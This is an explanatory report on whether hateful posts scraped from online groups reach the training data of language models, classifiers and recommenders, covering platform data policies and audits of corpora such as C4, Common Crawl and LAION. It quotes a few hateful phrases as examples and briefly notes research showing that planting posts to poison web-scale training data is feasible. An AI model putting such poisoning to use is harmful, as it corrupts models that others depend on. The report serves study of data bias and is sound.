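# Does scraped content from hateful online groups bias recommendation and classification models?

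## What is the question, and what does a reader need to know to follow it?

Someone on r/WhiteRights, a forum that Reddit has since banned, shared a text about the "anti White media" and "Islamic terrorists slaughtering our people". A crawler, a program that copies web pages automatically, added the text to the training corpus, the collection of writing from which OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 learned.

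In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman and colleagues (2020) found the document by tracing the corpus's contents back to the forums where people had shared them. Finding it in the corpus doesn't establish whether GPT-2 learned anything about Muslims from it, or whether any system built on such a model would then treat Muslims differently.

AI models learn from very large amounts of text, images and records of behaviour. Much of this is user-generated content, meaning the posts, comments, images and messages that a platform's users create. Some of it comes from hateful groups, which are online communities whose posts routinely attack people for their race, religion, sex or similar traits. The question is whether that material biases models trained on it, particularly the classifiers and recommenders that shape what people see online. Classifiers label posts as, for example, "hateful" or "not hateful".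 Recommenders choose or rank the items, posts, people or groups that a user sees.

### How models learn, and from what

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a language model's training. The developer feeds the model a stretch of text and has it predict the next word (or, in models such as Google's BERT, a word that the developer has blanked out). When the prediction is off, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right word a little more likely next time. The units it predicts are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) puts the pretraining data for Meta's Llama 3 at about 15 trillion tokens, while a 13-year-old may have met about 100 million words.

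Nobody labels this raw text as true or false, or as kind or cruel. The model is trained only to predict text, so it learns to imitate a hostile sentence the same way it learns to imitate a recipe.

Most of the text comes from web crawls, which are automated copies of public web pages. The largest open crawl is Common Crawl, which publishes a new snapshot every month. *What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021) reports that the late 2020 snapshot held 2.6 billion pages. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) notes that more than 80% of the tokens for the language model GPT-3 came from Common Crawl. A public crawl does not normally reach private groups, where only approved members can read posts, though those posts can spread in other ways.

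Before pretraining, developers can run a pretraining filter, a rule or classifier that removes unwanted documents or sentences from the corpus. They can also record data provenance: where each text came from, who made it, on what terms, and how it was changed. GPT-2's corpus lacked such a record. It had no web addresses, so Gehman and colleagues had to match its documents against an open replica that did, and could trace only the documents found in both.

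After pretraining, developers use post-training to make the model follow instructions and avoid harmful output. Typically, they collect good answers or have people rate the model's own answers, then train the model to produce answers like the good or preferred ones. Because post-training works on the model's output, the model may still contain an association that it seldom expresses. This is one reason to distinguish what a model has learned from what it does.

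A model represents associations through embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each stand for a word, image, user or item. Training adjusts these numbers so that similar things lie close together. "Doctor" ends up near "nurse" because the two words appear in similar sentences. If "Muslim" often appears in the same sentences as "terrorist", their embeddings can also move closer together.

People read posts and label each one, and a classifier learns from these examples to label posts it has not seen. *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum* (2018) contains sentences from Stormfront, the largest online community of white nationalists, each labelled by people. A hostile sentence has a very different role here than in pretraining because it is labelled "hateful". A detector needs such examples. Knight-Ingram, in *Hate speech in social media*, describes a University of Michigan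 report that urges platforms to build their detection models with data from extremist sites.

Raw text still affects classifiers. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) describes the now common practice of fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained language model a little further on a small labelled set. A hate-speech detector made this way is trained on hateful content twice, first without labels during pretraining and then with labels during fine-tuning.

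Recommenders learn mainly from user behaviour, such as clicks, follows, viewing time and group memberships. If many people who join a gardening group in one town also join an anti-immigrant group there, a recommender can learn that pattern and suggest the anti-immigrant group to other gardeners without processing either group's posts. Many recommenders also use the content of posts, often through embeddings from a language model.

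### Toxicity, hate speech, stereotype and bias

Toxicity is how rude, abusive or hateful a text is, usually as scored by an automatic classifier. For years the standard classifier has been Google's Perspective API, which will shut down on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Its developers asked people to rate internet comments from very toxic to very healthy. They defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to drive people out of a discussion, according to the wording reproduced by Discourse, a forum software maker. Under that definition, a comment can be toxic without targeting a group. Gallegos and colleagues and the bias benchmark *CEB* (2024) use the word more narrowly, for offensive language that attacks a social group or incites hatred of it. Toxicity rates from different studies may therefore not be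 comparable.

Hate speech requires a target. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* defines it as communication that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of their religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent, gender or another identity factor. This definition covers attacks on Muslims, for example, but not attacks on a tenet of Islam. International human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech, so researchers who label datasets have to choose their own.

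A stereotype is a fixed, usually negative generalisation about a group. Gallegos and colleagues give the example of associating "Muslim" with "terrorist".

Rude language and stereotypes can easily occur separately. Altemir Marinas and colleagues searched the German part of a filtered web corpus, prepared for a Swiss language model, for the phrase "Halt die Fresse", roughly "shut your trap". One result was a shop listing for a mug printed with the phrase, which is crude but doesn't generalise about anyone. By contrast, the sentence "We wish our Muslim neighbours well, but it is only sensible to search their bags twice" contains no rude words but stereotypes Muslims as dangerous.

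Members of hateful groups are often polite. For the study *Very Fine People*, Libby Hemphill's team at the University of Michigan compared language on Stormfront and in an alt-right Twitter network with that of general Reddit users. The team found that white supremacists used less profanity than is common, according to Israel National News. A toxicity scorer that relies on swear words will miss some of the most prejudiced text in a corpus while flagging harmless text that contains profanity.

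Text about hatred is different from hateful text. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) sort web pages into "toxic" ones, which promote harm, and "topical" ones, which discuss it, such as an encyclopedia article on the history of riots. The hard cases are news reports that repeat someone's hateful statement without endorsing it. Their tool, which uses a large language model to read each page, did noticeably worse on hate and violence than on sexual content, and they attribute this to such reports.

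All of these are properties of texts. Learned bias is a property of a model: a systematic difference in how it treats groups of people, acquired from its training data. Gallegos and colleagues set out a way to measure the difference. Choose a statistic M, for instance the share of harmless posts that a classifier wrongly flags. Work it out for posts about one group, G, and for posts about another, G′. The model satisfies group fairness on that statistic if

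|M(G) − M(G′)| ≤ ε

where ε is the largest gap that someone is prepared to tolerate. If a classifier wrongly flags 9% of harmless posts about Muslims and 3% of harmless posts about Christians, the gap is six percentage points. The mathematics supplies neither the statistic nor the tolerance, and Gallegos and colleagues are frank that both are value judgements.

A simpler check is to change only the identity term, a word that names a group of people, such as "Muslim", "gay" or "Mexican". If "my Muslim neighbour is moving out" gets a higher toxicity score than "my Christian neighbour is moving out", the model is reacting to the name of the group. Either check can reveal a difference in treatment, but not where the model got it.

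### Representational and allocational harm

In 2017, Solon Barocas and colleagues distinguished representational harm from allocational harm, and most later work has adopted the distinction. Representational harm concerns how a group is portrayed. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) uses the term for any negative, stereotypical, denigrating or unfair depiction of people on the basis of their identity. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) includes the example of a search engine that returns pornographic sites for "Black girls" but not for "white girls". Allocational harm concerns the loans, jobs, services and opportunities that members of a group get, as when a screening program passes over Black applicants.

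Classifiers and recommenders can damage how people see a group, and they can also deprive its members of resources. A recommender that keeps offering users posts portraying immigrants as criminals damages how those users see immigrants. When a classifier deletes an immigrant's harmless post, or a recommender ranks it so low that few people see it, that person loses an audience, which is a resource. *Position is Power* (2025) accordingly lists biased ranking and biased moderation among allocative harms.

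Sources disagree on the line between representational and allocative harm. Some systems work worse for certain people, as when a classifier misreads their dialect. Gallegos and colleagues class this as representational harm, *Position is Power* classes it as allocative harm, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) puts it in a third category, quality of service. *Reflections and New Directions* also treats allocational bias as a direct consequence of representational bias. That seems too strong for recommenders, which can deprive a group's members of an audience purely because other users scroll past their posts, even if the system contains no depiction of the group.

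*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) separates what a system does, such as producing a demeaning sentence, from the effect this has on people. Researchers still disagree about what counts as a representational harm and how to measure one. Technical studies mostly measure the output, so the effect has to be inferred.

### The four steps

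For scraped hateful content to bias a classifier or a recommender, four things must all be true:

1. The content is in the data. Text, images or behavioural records from hateful groups reached the training corpus, and no filter took them out.
2. The model learns the association. Training on this material ties a group to something hostile, so that, for example, "Muslim" moves towards "terrorist".
3. The association changes the output. The classifier labels some posts differently, or the recommender ranks something differently, because of what the model has learned.
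4. The change comes from that content, and not from ordinary prejudice elsewhere in the data, from the people who labelled the examples, or from the behaviour of users.

Hateful content can be in the training data without biasing the finished model. A hateful page in a corpus of billions of pages might have no measurable effect. Or a pretrained model might learn an association that fine-tuning then overrides, so that the finished classifier behaves as it would have without the hateful content.

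The easiest condition to forget is that the bias must be traced to its source, because a biased output looks the same whatever caused it. A corpus with no hateful posts could still link Muslims with terrorism if its news articles mention Muslims mostly in reports of attacks. Luccioni and Viviano raise the possibility that a model could also combine several innocuous examples into something objectionable. A classifier's bias may come from its labels. If annotators tend to mark any heated post about gay people as toxic, the model will learn to treat the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity. A recommender that learns from clicks may get its bias from its audience, since it will reproduce the preferences of whoever clicks. Gallegos and colleagues point out that the training procedure itself can amplify a bias beyond its level in the data.

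Few studies try to follow the whole chain. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) designed one that comes close, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They measured the political leanings of pretrained language models, built hate-speech and misinformation detectors on those models, and tested how fairly the detectors behaved. They studied political opinion rather than organised hatred, and did not study recommenders.

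The evidence differs in strength from step to step, mostly because some steps are much easier to check than others. Anyone with access to a corpus can search it for hateful content. To find out what a model learns from that content, researchers need to train at least two models that differ only in whether they received it. Trhlik and colleagues estimate that a single pretraining run for even a fairly simple BERT-style model takes more than 500 hours on a graphics processor. Controlled experiments therefore tend to use small models or brief additional training, and how far their results apply to large models is a matter of judgement. Researchers can also audit the systems people actually use by probing a finished model from outside, but without access to its training data they can seldom tell what caused the behaviour they find.

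## How do posts from online groups, public and private, get into training data?

Posts that anyone can read get into training data easily and by several routes. Posts in private groups mostly get in when a member copies them or when the company that stores them uses them for training. Whether a company uses a post can also depend on the kind of model. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says it keeps non-public posts out of the training data for its generative models, which produce text and images. It sets no such limit for the systems that moderate and rank posts.

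### Crawls, copies and leaks

Crawlers normally visit pages without logging in, so they can copy any forum that is open to all visitors, whatever its subject. Stormfront, the white nationalist forum, has long let visitors read many of its boards without an account. Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away by publishing a file called robots.txt, but compliance is voluntary.

A hateful group can shape a corpus even if no crawler copies its posts. OpenAI built GPT-2's corpus from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping a page if the post that linked to it had a score of at least three (roughly, votes in favour minus votes against). When members of a forum like r/WhiteRights shared and upvoted an article, they unknowingly helped choose the training data.

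Posts from private groups can end up on public pages, where crawlers can collect them. In its privacy policy, archived by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, Meta warns users that anyone who can see a post can download it, screenshot it or reshare it outside Meta's products. A crawler that finds a copy on a public page cannot tell that the original was private. Whole archives are sometimes leaked too. After the white nationalist rally in Charlottesville in 2017, the media collective Unicorn Riot published leaked chats in which the organisers had planned it. A crawler could not have entered the groups where those messages were posted. It is not publicly known whether any developer's corpus includes them.

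People can also plant posts on the open web to influence models trained later. Researchers showed in July 2026 that this is feasible at the scale of a web crawl, although a planted post must reach the crawl and pass the developer's filters. A few determined writers may account for some of the hostile text in a corpus, so the amount of such text is a poor guide to how many people hold hostile views.

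### What Meta takes from Facebook groups for generative AI

A platform can copy posts from its own servers without a crawler. Melinda Claybaugh, Meta's global privacy director, told Australian legislators that the company trains its AI partly on public Facebook and Instagram posts. GZERO Media's *Your Facebook and Instagram posts are now AI-training data* reports that the Facebook material goes back to 2007. In April 2025, Meta announced that it would also start using Europeans' public posts and comments, but not private WhatsApp conversations, according to Fortune's *European users’ public content and conversations will be used by Meta* (2025). PPC Land (2025) gives the start date as May 27 and says the plan covered only adults' accounts and let users object.

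Meta's current *Privacy Policy* (2025) took effect on December 16, 2025. For developing Meta's generative AI, it lists "public content you or others create or share", people's interactions with Meta's AI features, and information from partners and other third parties. The copy that ConductAtlas archived lists activity in public groups as "always public", so a member of a public group can't keep one comment out of that public content by choosing a narrower audience for it.

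Meta has said that it excludes non-public posts from AI training. On a website where volunteers review companies' terms, mttaggart, in *Your personal data is used for automated decision-making, profiling or AI training*, quoted Meta's Privacy Center in 2024: "We don't use posts or comments with an audience other than Public". When Meta launched its first consumer AI features in 2023, Mike Clark, a director of product management at the company, wrote in *Privacy Matters* that Meta had not trained the models behind those features on private posts, and that it does not train on private messages unless someone in the chat shares them with its AI.

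None of these statements mentions private groups by name. But Meta's policy treats a group's members as a separate audience from the public, so a post in a private group should be excluded.

The policy also lists the content of messages among the information Meta uses for "providing and improving" its products, which includes enabling people to create text and images with its AI. This probably refers to running the AI features rather than developing them, since an assistant has to process whatever a user shows it and AI development has its own entry. However, Meta does not explicitly distinguish the two uses.

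Meta has published a disclosure about its training data, of the kind that some laws now require. It lists publicly shared posts, licensed data and AI interactions as sources, but doesn't break them down by group or community. It also mentions "safety safeguards" without explaining what they remove. Public Facebook groups are thus a stated source of training data, but outsiders can't search the corpus to check Meta's account or tell how much of the data comes from hateful groups.

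#### When a private group becomes public

Since November 2025, administrators have been able to turn a private Facebook group into a public one. According to Meta's *New Facebook Update Gives Group Admins More Flexibility While Protecting Member Privacy*, when one administrator starts the change, Facebook notifies the others, and any of them can cancel it within three days. Ordinary members get a notice but can't stop the change.

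When a private Facebook group becomes public, everything members wrote before the change stays visible only to people who were already members, and to administrators and moderators. Anyone can read what members post afterwards, including people without a Facebook account. Facebook reminds members of this the first time they post or comment after the change.

The announcement does not mention AI training, but it seems fairly clear that the public content Meta uses for its generative models includes the group's new posts and not its old ones. A new comment under an old post is harder to classify, because Meta describes only comments on new content as visible to everyone. If the group later turns private again, people who join after that can also read posts from its earlier private period, so the audience for an old post can still grow.

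#### Has anything changed in 2026?

The rules on public content appear unchanged, because the copy of the policy that ConductAtlas archived in August 2026 was still dated December 2025.

In the autumn, Meta caused an outcry with new commercial terms that would have required business accounts to let it use content from their websites, including for training. Cole (2026), in *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta's New AI Training Terms. Now, They're On Pause*, reported that Meta postponed the terms from October 30 to November 20, removed the word "train", and put them on hold in early November. By then, a Norwegian court had granted a temporary injunction against them, and the UK's competition regulator had said it would investigate. The terms were not about posts in Facebook groups, though they could perhaps have covered a forum whose owner had a Meta business account.

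People in the EU and the UK can object to Meta's use of their information for AI. In *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, Cole (2026) tried to object using accounts based in the United States. The options did not appear from a US location. They appeared when the connection was routed through London, but the form then returned an error. A successful objection covers only one person's posts, so a hateful group's discussion stays in the data unless the people who wrote it object, and they may have little reason to.

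### Reddit's licences

Reddit sells access to posts and comments that a crawler would otherwise have to copy. In February 2024 it announced a deal that gives Google a continuous, structured supply of them through Reddit's data interface, and Google said it would train on them. Reuters put the price at about $60 million a year. OpenAI reached an agreement with Reddit that May. The companies said it would help OpenAI's tools understand and display Reddit content, but they were less explicit than Google about training.

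It is well documented that these deals exist, but the companies have not published a list of the forums the licences cover, or of any they leave out.

Licensed data might include less hateful content than crawled data. When Reddit bans a forum or moderators delete a post, the content should disappear from a live licensed feed. But a ban doesn't remove the copies that crawlers and archivists made beforehand, and a developer with a licence may well have those too.

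### Discord and the meaning of "public"

Discord is a chat platform made up of servers, which are communities with their own channels, rules and moderators. Some servers are closed to outsiders. Others appear in a directory called Discovery, where people can read public messages without joining.

Aquino, Bento and colleagues (2025), in *Discord Unveiled*, used that directory to build the largest collection of public Discord messages to date. They found 31,673 listed servers in November 2024 and chose a tenth of them at random. They spent just over two weeks downloading the messages in those servers' public channels through Discord's API, the interface that lets programs request data from the platform. The collection contains 2.05 billion messages by 4.74 million users on 3,167 servers, going back to Discord's launch in 2015.

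Aquino and colleagues replaced usernames with pseudonyms and scrambled the account numbers, but they acknowledge that no such process can guarantee anonymity. Anonymity makes very little difference to bias, because a model learns the same thing from an insult aimed at Mexicans whoever wrote it.

The dataset probably contains less hatred than Discord as a whole. Servers in the directory must have a welcoming environment and avoid graphic or sexual content, and those in the study had at least 1,000 members. Extremist groups do use Discord, helped by its practice of leaving moderation to each community, but an openly hateful server would have trouble getting listed. Aquino and colleagues released the messages for social research. A developer could also train a model on them, but the researchers do not report that anyone has.

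They also mention Pushshift, a detailed archive of Reddit posts and comments that researchers have used in the same way. A platform's later decisions about a post don't change the copies in archives like these. If a moderator deletes a message in 2026, it remains in a copy that someone made in 2024.

404 Media's 2024 report *A Spy Site Is Scraping Discord and Selling Users’ Messages* described a commercial service called Spy Pet that collected messages from Discord servers in bulk and sold access for as little as $5. The service also offered the data for training AI models. 404 Media tested Spy Pet and confirmed that it was collecting users' messages. Its operator claimed to cover more than 14,000 servers, 600 million users and 3 billion messages. The report gives no evidence that an AI developer bought any of the data.

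Aquino and colleagues point out that Discord's terms of use, which every user accepts, treat the servers in their study as public. In the same paper, they describe Discord's communication as "semi-private". Both descriptions are reasonable, because the terms determine who can read a message, while the person writing it is usually thinking about who is likely to read it.

Someone who posts a joke on a Discord server with 1,500 members may expect a few dozen of them to see it before it scrolls away, but not that a stranger will keep it for ten years or combine it with everything else they have written. Normally, a user's messages are spread across unconnected servers, and as 404 Media notes, only Discord can see them all together. Spy Pet let customers look up a person and read their messages from many servers at once.

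Facebook users can misjudge their audience in a similar way. Meta announced in *Privacy Matters* (2020) that it would start showing discussions from public groups across the Facebook app, including in the News Feed. Posts by a member of a small public group could then reach people who had never heard of the group.

Estimates of training data based only on well-known open forums will miss conversations that felt private to the people in them. This matters for bias as well as privacy, because people may express prejudice more freely in those conversations.

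### When a member shows a private chat to an AI assistant

In November 2025, a rumour spread that Meta was about to start feeding people's direct messages to its AI, and one post on X about it had 1.6 million views. PolitiFact found that Meta's new policy did not do this. The policy was about using people's conversations with Meta's AI to personalise what they see, so someone who asks the chatbot about hiking might get suggestions for hiking groups.

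One exception is messages that people choose to share with Meta's AI features. Meta may train its AI on these, according to a clarification it added to the post by Clark on November 21, 2025. If one member of a private chat pastes ten messages into a conversation with the assistant, the company may use them whether or not the people who wrote them agree. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) similarly reports that, under the December policy, Facebook records what others tell the AI about a user, including messages that the user sent them.

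Meta says that its assistant does not read a group chat just because it is available there. According to Clark's post, it receives only the messages, including replies, that mention it by name. This route is therefore narrow and depends on individuals choosing to address the assistant. A member of a hateful group might ask it to sharpen a post, or a worried relative might ask what a slur in a family chat means, and either would give it hostile text. Meta has not disclosed how much training material it gets this way.

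### The sale of company archives

Developers can also buy private messages. Spirit Airlines, an American budget carrier, shut down in May 2026, and in August Google won the bankruptcy auction for the airline's internal records with a $10 million bid. The archive holds about 100 million emails and 500 million workplace chat messages from Microsoft Teams, according to Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents*. Mercor, an AI hiring company, had offered $7.5 million. Google said the data could help improve its products and AI models.

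Hong (2026) reported in *‘Adding insult to injury’* that the flight attendants' union objected that the sale terms protected customers' data much better than employees' data, although the archive was mostly about employees. The union also feared that removing identities would leave the links between records intact, which might let someone follow an unnamed person through the archive.

There was some disagreement about who would check the removal of identifying details from the Spirit Airlines data. Google had chosen and paid the firm that would do it, according to The Next Web's *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data*. Ars Technica's *Flight attendants freaked out* (2026) reported that a court-appointed ombudsman would oversee the process, and that anyone who later bought access from Google would have to follow the same terms.

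Google then accepted tighter conditions, and the union withdrew its objection on November 9. Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on November 17. Under the terms listed in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* (Smalley, 2026), Google will not receive health records, drug and alcohol test results, safety and disciplinary records, or identification documents. An independent assessor, chosen together with the union, must review the data after identifying details are removed. Google has also promised not to try to identify anyone. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy company Cloaked, still sees a danger because each time someone copies, licenses or steals such a dataset, there is another chance to link its records and identify people.

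These terms protect privacy but do little about prejudice. An email that mocks Muslim colleagues reads much the same with the names removed. Excluding disciplinary records may remove some complaints about harassment but not the harassing messages themselves.

An American court has approved the sale of hundreds of millions of Spirit's non-public messages to a company that intends to train AI on them. The sale shows how private messages could reach training data, but it is not an example of hateful content doing so, since nothing suggests that Spirit's staff formed hateful groups. A failed social network might have a much more hateful archive to sell. It is uncertain whether a court would allow that sale, because the messages would belong to customers, whose data the Spirit deal left out.

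### Moderation and ranking models inside the platform

Meta's promise about non-public posts covers "AI at Meta", its name for its generative features and the models behind them. Facebook also runs moderation classifiers and ranking recommenders inside the platform, where Meta can process posts from both private and public groups.

Meta has been fairly open about how group posts are used to train its moderation technology. In August 2019, Facebook replaced its "closed" and "secret" groups with a single private setting. Davis explained in *Making Groups Privacy Settings Easier to Understand* that Facebook's detection technology would keep working across private and public groups. When the technology flags a post, or a user reports one, a trained reviewer decides whether it breaks the rules. Facebook then uses "these examples to train our technology" to find similar content. Davis does not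 discuss private posts separately in that passage, but the natural reading is that they become training examples too.

Meta's current policy is consistent with that reading. In the copy archived by ConductAtlas, Meta says it uses human review to train its algorithms to judge content as a person would. Among the data it uses for safety purposes, Meta lists posts, comments and the content of messages, "subject to applicable law", without limiting them to public material. A hateful post from a private group can therefore reach a moderation model, even though Meta says it keeps such posts out of its generative models. The post also comes with a reviewer's decision, unlike raw pretraining text.

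It is less clear what data Meta uses for ranking. Meta says it personalises what people see, including the groups it suggests, using the posts and comments they write, the content they view and how they react to it, the time they spend, and their connections. This list omits private messages, which are on the list for safety. Again, Meta does not say that it uses only posts or behaviour from public groups. It also says it considers whether a person's friends belong to a group before suggesting it. Davis explains that administrators can let a private group appear in search, so it can still be easy to find.

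But Meta's policy does not distinguish between using a record to decide what one person sees and training a model on it. A recommender might look up someone's group memberships when it makes a suggestion, or it might have learned from millions of past memberships which groups tend to share members, or both. Meta does not disclose whether it trains its ranking models on the text of private-group posts, whether those models learn from behaviour in private groups in the same way as in public ones, or what happens to a group's behavioural records after Facebook bans the group for hate. Researchers can't answer these questions by searching a web crawl, because the records stay inside the company.

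## How much hateful content do the training datasets contain?

Researchers who have audited open datasets estimate that between 0.2% and about 6% of the web pages in them are hateful. Much of the variation comes from how they measured. The lowest figures come from a tool designed to separate pages that promote hatred from pages that discuss it.

### Text from known hateful sites

In April 2023 the Washington Post audited C4, a corpus that Google made by filtering a single snapshot of Common Crawl, by looking up which websites its text came from. Google doesn't offer C4 for download, but researchers at the Allen Institute for AI had recreated it. According to Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources*, the researchers first gave the reporters a list of the top 1,000 sites. Those held only 8% of the tokens, so the reporters got the full list of 15.7 million sites and ranked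 them by how many tokens each supplied.

According to Gizmodo's *Meta's AI Is Partially Trained on Breitbart and Russia Today, Study Finds*, the white nationalist forum Stormfront ranked 27,505th among the dataset's sources. The message board 4chan ranked 484,297th. Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment campaigns, supplied 0.00004% of the tokens, while Google Patents, the largest source, supplied 0.46%.

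Stormfront ranks in the top 0.2% of sites but supplied very little of the text. Every site ranked above it supplied at least as much, so Stormfront accounts for at most one token in 27,505, or about 0.004%. It also supplied more than the programmer Simon Willison's blog, which ranked 106,649th with 189,767 tokens, according to Willison (2023). Since C4 holds roughly 150 billion tokens, Stormfront supplied between about 190,000 and 5.5 million. Kiwi Farms supplied the equivalent of a short novel, about 60,000 tokens.

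A ranking of sites misses hostile comments on ordinary websites. The reporters also couldn't categorise a third of the sites, often because they had gone offline. Google had removed pages containing words on a list of obscenities and slurs, so the Stormfront text left in C4 should mostly be the politer kind. Searching for single words doesn't help much either. The reporters found 72,000 mentions of "swastika", but the word also appears in history lessons and guides to Hindu temples.

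*RealToxicityPrompts* traced documents to hateful groups more directly. People had shared at least 4,000 of the roughly 8 million documents in GPT-2's corpus (0.05%) on r/WhiteRights and at least 40,000 (0.5%) on r/The_Donald, a forum Reddit had restricted access to. The true numbers are probably higher, because only about 29% of the documents were traceable. But these were pages that members had linked to, not their own posts, and many may have been ordinary news articles.

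### Hateful pages in web crawls

Researchers can also estimate the amount of hateful content by running a hate-speech detector on a sample of pages from any site. Luccioni and Viviano took 1% of the files in the late 2020 Common Crawl snapshot, which gave them 5.8 million pages after filtering by language, and tried three detectors. HateSonar, a fairly simple statistical classifier, flagged 4.02% of the pages. DELIMIT, which is based on BERT, flagged 5.24%. The third method flagged pages with at least three words or phrases from Hatebase, a database of hateful terms, and these made up 6.38% of the sample.

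The detectors found different kinds of content, even though these totals are close. The word list picked up racial slurs. HateSonar also caught debates about racial supremacy and racially charged conspiracy theories, while many of the pages DELIMIT flagged were pornography that mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups.

The word-list figure also depends heavily on how many listed terms a page must contain to count as hateful. The share is 17.78% of pages if one term is enough and 1.16% if ten are required, and neither figure is more correct than the 6.38%.

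Two of the three methods flagged a somewhat smaller share of well-written pages. Luccioni and Viviano scored each page by how closely its language resembled a high-quality source such as Wikipedia, then divided the pages into thirds. HateSonar flagged 3.47% of the best third and 5.09% of the worst, and the word list flagged 6.19% and 8.26%. DELIMIT flagged nearly equal shares, 5.77% and 5.66%. Some of the flagged pages in the best third may have been serious writing about racism, which these detectors weren't designed to exclude.

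Mendu and colleagues did try to exclude it. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb (a newer filtered version of Common Crawl). The table gives the share of pages in their "hate and violence" category.

| Dataset | Promotes hate or violence | Discusses it |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| C4 | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| FineWeb | 0.3% | 3.5% |

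Between six and twelve pages discuss hatred or violence for every page that promotes it. A detector that reacts to slurs and the names of groups will probably flag many of the pages that discuss it. This can't fully explain the higher figures from Luccioni and Viviano, since the two Common Crawl columns add up to only 1.4%. Pornography, which Mendu and colleagues count separately at 2.2% of Common Crawl, may account for some of the rest.

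Hateful content makes up at least as large a share of the filtered corpora as of the raw crawl. The filters removed many shopping pages and much of the pornography, which fell to 0.5% of C4 and 0.9% of FineWeb. News and discussion, including hateful material, therefore make up a larger share of what remains.

Mendu and colleagues tested their tool on 491 pages that experts had labelled. Of the pages it flagged as hateful or violent, 73% were, and it found 61% of all the hateful or violent pages. The missed pages suggest that the true share is higher than 0.3%, but it could also be lower. The researchers deliberately used a much higher proportion of harmful pages in the test set than exists on the open web. When hateful pages are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false alarms than correct detections. It seems safest to read 0.3% as "a few pages in a thousand".

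### Image captions

Models that connect images with text, such as the image generator Stable Diffusion, learn from captioned images. The largest open collections come from LAION, whose volunteers took images from Common Crawl along with their alt-text, the description that a web page attaches to an image. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) examined whether the captions became more hateful as these collections grew. It compared the 400 million image-caption pairs in LAION-400M with the about 2 billion in LAION-2B, the English part of its successor.

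They sampled 3.2 million captions from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger. An open-source tool called pysentimiento gave each caption a probability of being hateful, and separate ones for being targeted at someone and for being aggressive. Their measure, the Hate Content Rate, is the percentage of captions that score above a chosen threshold P:

HCR(P) = 100 × (captions scoring above P) ÷ (captions checked)

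The rate was 0.298% for LAION-400M and 0.344% for LAION-2B at a threshold of 0.5. It was higher for the larger dataset at every threshold tested.

Birhane and colleagues describe this as an increase of nearly 12%. That figure is deliberately cautious, because it compares the top of the uncertainty range for the small dataset with the bottom of the range for the large one. The central estimates differ by about 15%, or roughly five more hateful captions in every 10,000. The total number of hateful captions rose from about 1.2 million to about 8 million, mostly because the dataset is so much bigger.

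It isn't clear that size caused the higher rate. LAION keeps an image and its caption only if they score high enough on an automatic measure of how well they match, and it lowered the required score from 0.30 to 0.28 for the larger dataset. Birhane and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation. The larger dataset was somewhat worse, but it might not have been with stricter selection.

The detector also classifies a broad range of text as hateful. It gave a score of 0.90 to a headline claiming that Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants, and 0.97 to what appears to be a caption for sadomasochistic pornography. Among images that LAION's own classifier rated as explicit, 6.25% of captions scored as hateful, compared with 0.24% for the rest. Like DELIMIT, the tool partly measures degrading sexual text. A model may well learn something hostile about women from such text, but it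 does not come from organised hate groups.

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, looked for hostile associations instead of hateful sentences. They used automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender and race of people across nearly the whole dataset, then searched the captions for 63 crime-related words. Relative to their share of the dataset, people labelled Middle Eastern appeared with those words about three times as often as expected, people labelled Black 51% more often, and people labelled white 22% less often.

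The race labels are unreliable for individuals, since even two human annotators agreed only moderately. But the gap for Middle Eastern people seems too large for labelling errors to explain. These captions need not be hateful, since ordinary news photographs could produce the same pattern, and a hate-speech detector would flag none of them. Such patterns matter whatever their origin, because Birhane and colleagues have separately found models trained on LAION that label Black and Latino men as criminals.

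### Languages other than English

Mendu and colleagues examined only English pages, and the evidence for other languages is thinner. Altemir Marinas and colleagues made about 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German web text fully searchable, rather than relying on samples. They then searched it for lists of slurs and curses in each language. Exact searches returned an average of about 5,300 matches per German term, and the French and Italian averages were similar.

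These counts don't show what fraction of the pages is hateful, and the lists mix slurs with general rudeness. The project demonstrated the search tool, which anyone could use to investigate a particular slur or group.

*The German Commons* (2025) reports very different results for German. Its corpus of 154 billion tokens was built from openly licensed text rather than a general web crawl. A classifier scored the paragraphs from 0 to 7 for hostility in five categories, including race, religion and gender. No paragraph scored above 3, the highest score that still counts as non-toxic, and on average 95% scored 0. Choosing sources by licence probably keeps out a lot of abuse, but the classifier may also have missed some, since it found no toxic paragraphs in a corpus this large.

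### Why the percentages don't compare

Estimates of how much toxic content a dataset contains depend on how toxicity is measured. The clearest example is OpenWebText, the open replica of GPT-2's training data. *RealToxicityPrompts* found that 2.1% of its documents were toxic, meaning that Perspective API gave the document a score of at least 0.5. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), an analysis of ten corpora, found that 16.5% were toxic, almost eight times as many. It used a different classifier and applied it to each sentence, counting a document as toxic if any sentence was.

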